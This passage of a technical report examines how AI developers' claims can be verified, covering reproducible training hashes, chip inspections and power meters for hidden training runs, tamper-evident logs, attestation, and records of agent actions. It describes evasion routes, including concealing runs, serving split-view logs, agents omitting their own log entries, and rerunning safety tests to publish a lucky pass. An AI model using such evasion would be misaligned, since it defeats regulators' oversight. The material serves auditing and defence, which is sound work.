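If the tolerance is the weak point, one solution is to require an exact match instead, but rounding makes this difficult. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, and the small differences compound over millions of steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that if an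 outsider repeats an ordinary training run and gets a different hash, the mismatch proves nothing.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia processor by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how the trainer rounded. Their largest model had 117 million parameters.

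Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further in September 2026. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every machine. An auditor can repeat any step on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor, or on an ordinary processor, and should get the same result to the last bit. The log binds the data, the starting weights and the hash after each step to the final model, and training on a single undeclared document would change the hash.

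The team puts the training time at about five times that of well-optimised ordinary training, excluding the time spent hashing, which the real run did at every step. With hashing included, their figures imply that the run took almost seven times as long as ordinary training.

Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared, but it does so only after auditors have repeated every step. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so if only one had been altered, someone who checked 850 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Gensyn's answer is to spread the work among many volunteers, who can do it because Gensyn published the data and checkpoints. Most leading developers would refuse to publish theirs. Auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary.

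A trusted execution environment (TEE) can certify a training run without anyone having to repeat it. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues had a chip sign a statement linking a model to its dataset, training algorithm and settings. Training their small image classifier took 514 seconds, and producing the attestation took about five milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would remove the need to trust the chip, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

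### Runs that nobody declared

Even if a developer's training record is true in every detail, the developer could still have trained a second model on other chips, or on the same chips a month later. Shavit points out that a company that voluntarily published its training records would not prove that it had trained nothing else.

Shavit's proposal therefore starts with the chips:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves a hash of the weights in its memory.
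2. The developer must produce a training record that accounts for every saved hash.
3. A registry lists who owns each chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and examine them.

A hidden run would leave hashes that no declared record explains. If a share *q* of the chips holds such evidence, inspecting *s* random chips misses it with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. Large runs use more chips for longer, which makes them easier to catch. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year an owner of 100,000 chips would face if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end:

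| Size of training run | Operations | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 |
| Projected trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 |

The second step needs a dependable way to check training records, and Shavit acknowledged that none existed. The guarantee would also cover only the monitored chips. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and others would need exemptions because their owners use them for work such as climate modelling, which nobody could reliably distinguish from training.

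*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into separate tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, account for all the computing in known data centres, and look for hidden data centres. Training records help mainly with declared work. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so excellent records add little if nobody is looking for hidden chips.

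Inspectors account for a known data centre by comparing its capacity with its declared work. Suppose its chips could have performed 4 × 10^25 operations in three months, and the company proves that it trained a model with 10^25. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so the run might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. That leaves 2.5 × 10^25 unexplained. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so the chips may have spent the remaining time waiting for data. Or they may have trained a second model with more computation than the first.

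A dishonest company would also want to exaggerate how much computing its declared work needed. Proof-of-learning would have helped here if its claim had held, because a valid log would have shown that someone did the computing.

Confirming that chips were busy answering users is easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's answers exactly, without slowing the service, if the company records details such as the hardware and exact weights and its software avoids one kind of operation. Random checks work well here because the inspector is looking for a pattern of false entries. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting a false reporting rate of 0.1%.

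Cankaya and colleagues also propose a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre by cable. A company could still train a secret model inside, but would struggle to get it out through the monitored cables. The design depends on inspectors having secured the building against other ways of removing the model.

Power readings offer evidence that does not come from the company's chips. Training typically alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes a site's power use rise and fall. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs at sites whose operators claimed to be serving users, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Even the most effective concealment tested failed within a day in at least 87% of runs. In small-scale training, that concealment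 also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

Nobody has confirmed these figures at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms. The simulations also assumed that operators claimed to be doing something other than large-scale training. A site with one declared large run would show the pattern anyway, so the result does not establish that a meter could reveal a second run alongside it.

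None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The distinctive network traffic of training stays inside the building.

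A developer could also spread a training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, auditing suspicious purchases and inspecting sites, since finding even one site may expose the rest. It argues that no single method would defeat a determined state, but that the methods together could uncover a secret run.

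## Tamper-evident logs of software and AI activity

A company that has to show how it trained a model, or what its AI agents did last month, needs records that it could not have rewritten undetected after questions arose. With a tamper-evident log, anyone who kept a short fingerprint of the log can detect later changes, though the operator can still enter false information or leave things out. The best-tested example, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that identify websites. Apple keeps a similar log of the software on its AI servers, and several proposals would record agents' actions in the same way.

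### A tree of hashes

An operator could simply hash the whole log, but then nobody could check one entry without downloading all the others. A Merkle tree solves this. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only one hash, the *root*, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the second version of the Certificate Transparency specification, define the two steps as

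leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

parent = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one entry changes its leaf and every hash above it, up to the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, and publishes the result as a *tree head*.

Suppose a log has eight entries and a user wants proof that entry 3 is among them. The operator supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The user hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

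Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this *inclusion proof*. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Sending every leaf would take about 34 megabytes.

A second kind of proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. If the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today, the operator supplies the hashes covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Writing these as *a*, *b* and *c*, the user checks that

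yesterday's root = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

today's root = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ H(1 ‖ *b* ‖ *c*))

Both roots depend on the same *a* and *b*, so the first six entries have not changed. This *consistency proof* needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 2^20 entries. Someone who has only today's root cannot use it, so somebody outside the company has to keep the old roots.

### What Certificate Transparency was built to detect

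Browsers accept website certificates from hundreds of certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a false one by mistake or after a break-in. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) recounts the best-known case, in which an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a valid certificate for google.com in July 2011. Google's servers were untouched, so the company had no obvious way to find out. The certificate was discovered on 28 August, after large-scale interception of users' connections in Iran.

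Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed, works as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits each certificate to a public log. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time.
2. The website sends the promise to browsers along with its certificate. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack one.
3. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates that nobody requested.

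The logs give a website's owner a chance to notice a false certificate, but they don't prevent one from being issued. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued certificates for two Google subdomains without a request. Google employees found them in the logs within three days, and the certificates were revoked immediately. The correctly recorded entries helped only because Google was reading the logs.

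### Four theorems and an assumption

Dowling and colleagues proved four properties of the design:

- An operator cannot present two different lists of entries for the same root.
- An operator cannot prove that an entry is included if the list for that root leaves it out.
- An operator cannot produce a valid consistency proof between two roots unless the older list is the beginning of the newer one.
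- A dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for omitting an entry that it did include.

Anyone who could violate one of the first three could also find two inputs with the same hash. The fourth also requires unforgeable signatures.

Dowling and colleagues list threats that the proofs leave out. They do not consider parties that fail to act, such as a monitor that finds a false certificate and tells nobody. They also point out that cryptography cannot force an operator to log an entry it has promised to log. If the operator misses the deadline, though, the signed promise becomes evidence against it.

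The most important condition is that monitors and auditors share every tree head they see. The first three theorems concern a single root, or two roots with a proof connecting them. They do not rule out an operator showing different people two separate logs, each internally consistent. A website owner might read one that contains no suspicious certificates while a victim's browser relies on the other log.

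This is called a *split view*. The design is meant to reduce the need for trust, but Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view gets around the auditing in their specification. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone supplies a remedy.

### Why browsers never compared notes

The intended remedy was *gossip*, in which browsers, websites and auditors exchange the tree heads and promises they have received. Two different roots for a log of the same size would expose the operator. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) describes gossip as simple in theory but "remarkably hard in practice".

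Privacy is the main obstacle, because sending an auditor the certificates a browser has seen reveals which websites its user visits. A browser could instead return each promise to the website it came from, but *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) warns that websites could use gossip data to track people. Browsers could also gossip directly with each other, but they have no obvious way to find each other. The 2018 proposal had routers collect tree heads that cross the network unencrypted, which would require changing the networks.

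No major browser adopted the general exchange that the 2016 proofs assumed. Chrome introduced a narrower, opt-in check that sends Google some of the promises browsers have received so that Google can look for the matching log entries. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses this check in Tamarin, a protocol verification tool. In the model, transparency still fails because a log operator can hide an entry, but investigators can now establish afterwards which operator was dishonest.

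Even this audit depends on the monitor. In one counterexample, an untrusted monitor receives the false certificate and ignores it, so the audit never happens. Anyone can run an ordinary monitor, but not every monitor can perform this audit. Google keeps the document describing its server-side auditing internal. Apple forbids the logs it accepts from presenting conflicting views to different parties. It can remove a log for breaking this rule, but only after someone discovers the conflict.

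### What independent witnesses add

Newer logs use *witnesses*, independent parties who sign tree heads, so that browsers and other clients don't have to gossip. A witness stores the last tree head it saw from each log. When the operator sends a new one with a consistency proof, the witness signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Clients reject any tree head that lacks enough witness signatures. An operator therefore has to deceive the witnesses before it can deceive a client, whereas gossip detects the deception only afterward.

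Running a witness takes few resources because it stores one tree head per log and never reads the entries. This also means it cannot judge what the entries contain. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Other people have to read the log to check that.

Whether everyone sees the same log also depends on how many witness signatures clients require. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, software engineer Valsorda's worked example of a log for encryption keys, clients require signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member. If that witness is honest, it will not sign two conflicting histories, so everyone sees the same log.

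Valsorda writes that users are protected unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the operator. This slightly overstates the protection in this set-up, because one dishonest witness in the overlap can remove it. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver. A user worried about Geomys itself would need signatures from both of the other witnesses, and would have to accept an outage whenever either was offline. The example uses a testing list, so the problem illustrates the importance of choosing witnesses carefully and is not a flaw in a finished product.

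It is also hard to count how many witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev reports 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world, but one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network and backs all 15 with its reputation. According to the site, more independent operators would strengthen the system.

Ordinary web certificates may eventually carry witness signatures. Under the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (July 2026), each certificate authority would log everything it issues. A certificate would contain the authority's signature, signatures from witnesses (other parties who check the log), and an inclusion proof. Browsers would receive evidence that the entry is in the log, whereas today they usually receive a promise to add it.

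### Apple's log of server software

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger AI model than a phone can run. It promises that nobody else, including Apple's own staff, can see users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a log supports that promise:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on its servers in an append-only log.
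2. A server attests to its measurements and its public key.
3. The user's device compares the measurements with the log. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears there.

The device refuses any build that Apple has not listed in the public log. Without the log, Apple could sign a special build that copied one person's requests, and the device would accept the signature. Apple can still list a bad build, but researchers can see that it exists if they see the same log as the device.

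Apple commits to publishing each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A device could therefore trust software for up to three months before researchers can inspect it. Researchers also receive mostly compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code, although Apple publishes some security-critical source code and offers tools for running the software on a Mac.

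In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the software attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This reduces the damage from one stolen or misused key, which matters after the forged Intel attestations of 2025. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview.

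Apple still decides which software its devices trust, wherever the servers are. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software underneath the protected virtual machines, so outsiders can examine somewhat more than before.

The log covers only the software that Apple's servers are allowed to run. The servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging, because a record of conversations would defeat the system's purpose of keeping them private. An investigator could use the log to establish which program was allowed to answer on a given day, but not what it told anyone.

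### Signed records of what agents do

Other proposals do aim to record activity. KNOX, for instance, signs a graph of every agent action its monitor detects. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has a more general design, in which someone signs a statement about an item, such as a software release, and submits it to a log service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, logs it, and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone can later check the receipt without contacting the service.

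SCITT began with software, but individual contributors have submitted drafts to the IETF that define similar signed records for AI agents' conversations and tool calls. Anyone may submit a draft, and these are not IETF standards. A receipt would show who signed a record and that the service registered it. A company that signed a false account of what its agent did would still receive a valid receipt, though it could not later deny having signed the account.

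Gloria Z suggests building the recording into attested software. The program that runs the model would record some details of each request and the computing it used, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. An entry is fixed only once someone outside the company holds a tree head that covers it. If the program adds a summary every hour, the log gives no protection against changes made during that hour.

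Records of AI use also contain private data, so most designs log hashes instead. If Valsorda's keyserver logged plain hashes of email addresses, someone could guess an address, hash it and look for a match. The same attack would work on a short or predictable prompt. Valsorda prevents it by using a hash that only the keyserver can compute. Adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, as in an ordinary commitment, would also prevent guessing.

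A hash also cannot be turned back into the data. Valsorda notes that a keyserver that lost an original key would look exactly like one refusing to show monitors a malicious key. An auditor of AI records would face the same ambiguity if a company said it had accidentally deleted the prompts for one afternoon.

### Unaltered, shared, complete and true

People who call a log "tamper-proof" may have any of four properties in mind:

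| Property | What provides it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the entry | Hashes and consistency proofs | Someone outside kept an earlier tree head |
| Everyone sees the same log | Witness signatures, or comparing tree heads | Enough honest witnesses |
| Every relevant event has an entry | Recording at a point that events cannot avoid | Where that point is, and who controls it |
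| The entry was true when made | Evidence from outside the log | Who or what made the record, and whether a reader can check it |

The first is cryptographic, and the second is partly so. The other two depend on how the company records events and who looks at the results.

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 purchases in a year and the log omits 100 of them. Every inclusion proof for the other 9,900 is valid, and so is every consistency proof. An auditor who picks entries from the log will never find a missing one, however many they check. If the auditor instead picks 300 purchases at random from the suppliers' invoices, the chance of finding at least one gap is

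1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The invoices help because the company did not write them, but they would not help with actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as an agent reading a confidential file.

What a log can miss depends on where the recording happens. If the agent writes its own log, it can skip an entry through a bug or on purpose. A gateway that handles all the agent's tool calls will catch those omissions, but not actions that bypass it. Attested software can make it hard for the operator to switch off the recording but, as with undeclared training runs, it cannot reveal work done outside that software.

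Gloria Z describes a scheme that starts from network traffic. All encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and an inspector picks some of it at random. The company must use an inclusion proof to show that it had already declared the work behind that traffic, then repeat the computation to show that the declaration was accurate. This tests whether the declarations are both complete and accurate, but only for work whose results leave through the gateway.

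Log entries can also mislead in ways that software won't detect. A log might record that a manager approved each of an agent's purchases. If the manager clicked "approve" 400 times in ten minutes, the log accurately records the clicks, but a regulator would be wrong to read it as evidence of human review. Someone has to look at the timestamps and judge whether the manager had time to review the purchases.

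Readers also need the latest entries. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring tool did not check how recent its tree head was, so an operator could have hidden new entries by serving an old tree head. Checking the times on witnesses' signatures fixes this. An inclusion proof also does not show that an entry is the most recent on its subject. A log might still contain a valid entry for a safety approval that a later entry withdrew, and at present a monitor has to download the whole log to check for a withdrawal.

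### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 is the EU AI Act's rule on record-keeping. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. These systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The recording must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
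- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the article requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For most other systems, it does not list the events to be logged.

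These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above. Amendments adopted that year postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence, and it does not mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or independent witnesses. A company could keep its logs in an ordinary database that its staff can edit and still comply with the article's wording. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work. That second requirement might cover an outsider who edits the logs, but the provider's own administrator is not an outsider.

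The article partly addresses completeness, because a system that could not record relevant events would not comply. But the provider largely decides which events are relevant and builds the recorder. Adding a Merkle tree and several witnesses to such a log would make a company's records more credible in a later dispute, but would not help it explain to a regulator why the system was never set up to record a particular event.

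## What the cases share and how to audit a claim

In most of the earlier cases, somebody made a public claim that went further than the evidence. The table compares the main ones.

| Case | Public claim | What is bound together | Whom a user must trust | What failed or remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder | Two users have confirmed each other's identity | Two random numbers, without the responder's name | Every user, and everyone they contact | Bob could not be sure that Alice meant to reach him |
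| WPA2 handshake | Researchers proved it correct | The session key, the master key and two nonces | Everyone who has the master key | The proof left out key installation, so packet numbers could repeat |
| OCB2 | The encryption has a security proof | Each block of a message and its position | Whoever checked the proof | Attackers could forge and read messages |
| Direct anonymous attestation | A genuine chip signed, and nobody can tell which | The message and a credential for the chip's key | The issuer that vetted the chip | Insecure schemes met the definitions |
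| Attested TLS | Only the attested program can read the user's data | Usually the software's hash, a public key and a nonce | The chip maker, and the program that guards the private key | The report lacks the connection's shared secret |
| Chip attestation | This chip loaded this software | The software's hash, a nonce and a certified key | The maker and whoever holds the machine | People with physical access signed false reports |
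| Attestable Audits | Users are talking to a compliant model | Hashes of the model, test code and questions, with the score | The chip maker, the machine's holder and the auditor | Whether the score predicts behaviour in use |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The advertised filter checked this answer | The wrapper's measurement and a hash of the exchange | The chip maker, and the companies hosting the models | Whether the filter catches unsafe answers |
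| ZK-SR117 | The model's approval rates differ by this much | The proof and the committed rows | The bank that supplied the rows | Whether the rows are genuine and the bank uses this model |
| Proof-of-learning | Faking a record costs at least as much as training | Checkpoints and batches of data | The verifier, who sets the tolerance | Much cheaper fakes passed |
| Certificate Transparency | Website owners can discover false certificates | Log entries and a signed root | Monitors, and people who compare roots | Whether everyone sees the same log |

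### Six causes of failure

Sometimes nobody stated the goal, which is partly why people could still argue about whether Needham–Schroeder was broken. In other cases the analyst assumed too weak an adversary. The 1989 analysis covered only honest users, and chip makers exclude attackers with physical access to the chip from their threat models. A threat model that is adequate for one buyer can be too weak for another.

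Models also leave out steps, such as key installation in the Wi-Fi proof and start-up in the earlier models of Intel's attestation. Both steps seem routine, which may be why nobody included them. Some proofs were wrong, such as OCB2's, and so were the early definitions for anonymous attestation.

An assumption can also seem reasonable in theory but fail in practice, as did the one behind proof-of-learning's tolerance and the expectation that browsers would compare what they had received from Certificate Transparency logs.

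Finally, people mistake a true result for a broader one. Most of the AI cases have this problem. People treat a signature on a test score as proof that the model is "compliant", or a fair sample of loan decisions as proof that the bank is fair.

The cause of a problem determines how it can be found. A proof assistant can catch a misapplied theorem. Finding a missing step requires someone to compare the model with the real system, which took twelve years for Wi-Fi. A reader can spot an inflated claim without any mathematics by comparing it with the result.

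### When the party under inspection owns the machine

Alice and Bob both wanted their protocol to work, and so did the laptop's owner and the router's owner. Each pair wanted to keep somebody else out, and the cryptography served both members of the pair.

An AI company that has to satisfy a regulator may gain from a false result. It often owns the machine, which gives it the physical access that chip makers exclude from their threat models. It also chooses the inputs, such as which software to load, which rows to commit to and which events to log.

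The company can try again, too. Suppose a model that ought to fail a safety test has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company runs the test 20 times in private and publishes only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to show is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The signature on that pass would be genuine, but the signed score does not include how many times the test ran, which the regulator needs to know.

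Failures may also stay hidden longer. Google found the false certificates for its own subdomains because it had a strong reason to look. If a false attestation conceals a dangerous model, the people at risk take no part in the attestation and may never hear of it. Outsiders could find the mistake in OCB2 by reading a published paper, but much of the evidence about an AI system is inside a company.

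Alice could only refuse to talk to Bob, but a regulator with legal powers can choose the random number, demand to see the machine, and penalise a company that cannot produce its records.

### Nine questions for an auditor

These questions apply to any claim of this kind. Their order matters, because each answer narrows what the next one has to cover.

1. What is the exact sentence? Write down what the company wants people to believe, then what the evidence supports. "Our AI is private" is too vague to check. "Only the program with this hash can read this request" can be compared with a report.
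2. Which values did the chip sign, or the prover commit to? Anything in the claim that has no counterpart among them needs separate evidence. In attested TLS, the missing counterpart was the shared secret.
3. Who supplied each value? A chip will sign whatever a program places in the report's data field. For every value that came from the company, ask whether the check would have noticed a different one.
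4. How old is the evidence? The signature and the measurement may have different ages. For a log, ask when somebody outside the company last saw its root.
5. What lies outside the evidence? Common examples are settings loaded after the measurement, models on another company's servers, and undeclared chips.
6. Who sets the expected values? If the company does, a match shows only that it agrees with itself.
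7. Whom does the threat model exclude? Compare them with the people who have a reason to cheat. If the company's own technicians are in both groups, the attestation needs support from some other kind of evidence.
8. Is the analysed version the deployed one? A proof may concern an earlier draft, and an audit may concern a smaller model.
9. What happens when a check fails? The connection may close, or the software may write a line in a file and carry on.

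Companies may find the first question the hardest to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. No settled methods exist either for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

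*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. That would at least push developers to write the claims down. It would not fully answer Cotra, because a claim such as "This model will never resist being shut down" can be clear and still untestable.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

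An AI company that installs its model on a customer's servers normally has only a contract to stop the customer from misusing the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard that is supposed to add a technical barrier. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the Weight Custody Manifest works:

1. The model's builder encrypts the weights and sets conditions for the machine that may decrypt them.
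2. The program on the customer's machine asks a *key broker* for a single-use challenge.
3. The processor, and the graphics processor where the builder requires it, signs evidence that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and an encryption key for that launch.
4. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the revocation status and the freshness of the evidence. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only that program can open it.

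Several of the nine questions have good answers here. The claim is specific, and the challenge provides freshness. The builder sets the conditions and has the most to lose if they are too loose. If a check fails, the customer gets no key. The builder can also withdraw access later, though an auditor would want to know what then happens to a program that has already decrypted the weights.

The standard's weak point is its threat model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard protects the model from the customer, but some customers insist on infrastructure they control. Nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the chip produced it or someone used a key taken from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the published research on physical attacks. The standard therefore offers more protection when the customer rents machines from a cloud provider that the builder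 trusts.

The question about versions also needs care. Anyone can run the public demonstration, but it puts the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite runs 91 checks against invented certificate authorities and skips the graphics processor's cryptography. Passing all 91 would show that the code's logic works as written, but the checks do not test a chip.

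OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence for the claim, but it comes from the company itself and does not show whether the system would resist a hostile customer with physical control of the server. A builder would still need to test the machine it plans to use.

### An audit of Venice's encrypted service

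Venice sells access to AI models and offers an end-to-end encrypted option. Bednar spent a few days checking what this option covers and reported the results in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. Bednar wrote one of the tools for connecting to the service, so the review was not disinterested, but the findings are not promotional.

The user's computer encrypts each prompt with a key from an Intel attestation. A gateway, which a company called Phala runs inside a TEE, decrypts the prompt and sends it over a new encrypted connection to an attested router. The router forwards it to a machine with GPUs. The "end to end" encryption therefore reaches only as far as the gateway, and the user has to rely on other checks after that.

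Bednar verified the attestations as far as the second machine and found these limits:

- The gateway runs a development version of its system software and assembles its code at start-up from a stored cache. The measurement therefore does not identify the exact code.
- Somebody may have installed a key that lets an administrator log in to the gateway. The attestation does not reveal whether anyone did.
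- The measured settings permit public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The software that serves the model, and the model's weights, are outside the measurement.
- The gateway checks the next machine's attestation and records the result, but a failed check does not stop the request.

The last finding damages the case for trusting the whole chain. A user directly sees only the first machine's attestation. In Bednar's general explanation of such systems, the user can still trust the second machine because the first runs known code that refuses to continue if the second fails its check. On Venice's route, the code continues even when that check fails, so a user could at best learn from the record afterward that their prompt had gone to an unverified machine.

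The missing weights need not affect privacy, but they leave the user with no cryptographic evidence of which model answered. A regulator could not use this attestation to check whether Venice was serving an approved model.

Bednar still rates the service above an ordinary promise not to keep logs. That seems fair, since outsiders could find these faults only because there was an attestation to examine. According to Bednar, a separate report by Andrew Miller reached the same general conclusion, that attestation covers only parts of Venice's system. Miller also runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty such services every day.

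The encrypted option also cannot carry the structured messages that agents use to call tools, so an agent tends to break down after a few exchanges. People who want to run agents therefore have a reason to switch to one of Venice's less protected options, where the attestation no longer covers them.

### TLS 1.3, analysed before anyone depended on it

Formal analysis did much better with TLS 1.3. *Verifying Real-World Security Protocols*, Bhargavan's slides for the IETF, lists thirteen named attacks on earlier versions of TLS and their implementations between September 2011 and August 2016. Researchers began analyzing TLS 1.3 while the IETF was still writing it.

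They produced cryptographic proofs for drafts 5, 9 and 10, and symbolic analyses of drafts 10, 18 and 20. Draft 18 also received machine-checked proofs and verified implementations. The designers changed the protocol to make it easier to analyse, although Bhargavan concedes that performance sometimes took priority over security.

One of Bhargavan's examples shows how to arrive at an accurate claim. The first query asks ProVerif whether a message from a client to a server stays secret. ProVerif finds a counterexample in which an attacker has the server's private key. With that case excluded, it finds another, in which the connection uses a weak encryption algorithm. Bhargavan keeps adding conditions until ProVerif finds no more counterexamples. The final result is that messages between two honest parties stay secret if:

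- the connection does not use a weak encryption algorithm
- the connection does not use weak numbers for its key exchange
- the server never signs with a weak hash function
- the server never takes part in an older kind of key exchange from TLS 1.2

The last two conditions include the word "never," so they cover everything the server does, including its connections with other people over the older protocol. A user cannot check them by examining their own connection.

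Modeling the protocol took about 500 lines. The threat model took another 400 and the security goals 200, so more than half of the model describes the attacker and what counts as success. An AI compliance claim could benefit from giving a similar share of its text to these two things.

Even this effort missed a flaw, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019 and called Selfie. One of the slides describes all modes of TLS 1.3 as provably secure, but Selfie affects devices that authenticate with a secret key agreed in advance instead of certificates. If a device uses the same key as both client and server, it can end up connected to itself and authenticate itself as its partner, so mutual authentication fails even though nobody has stolen the key.

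The existing proofs did not cover the case where one device plays both roles. Ordinary web browsing is unaffected, because websites authenticate with certificates. Drucker and Gueron also supplied a model that makes the missing assumption explicit, so the protocol's users now have a more accurate statement of what it guarantees. This is a small exception compared with the thirteen earlier attacks, and it supports the case for both early analysis and reading the assumptions.

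### Tools that are ready, and whom they work against

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. It relies on May 2026 documents describing four commercial platforms, run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of the twenty already have a commercial technical basis, such as usage meters, output filters and limits on how many requests a customer can send.

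The fifteen do not include the main cryptographic methods. Ansari estimates that TEE attestation of AI answers is two to three years away on these platforms, and that hardware-backed certificates for each answer and zero-knowledge proofs need perhaps five to ten years of research. The first estimate would look different if the survey had included Apple and Meta, whose private AI services already use attestation.

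A commercial basis is also not enough to make a working form of oversight. The fifteen include reports of safety evaluations, but none of the platforms cryptographically signs the results. They also include signatures on a model's reasoning and tool calls. Anthropic's signature, for example, lets its own system recognise Claude's reasoning when a customer sends it back. An outside investigator would need a stronger kind of signature to establish where a record came from.

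Ansari then rates how well each method works against adversaries at three levels of capability and in four roles. The *deployer*, who runs the model for others, is the most relevant role for compliance. Of the 60 ratings for deployers (twenty methods at three levels), 11 are "adequate", 20 "partial" and 29 "inadequate".

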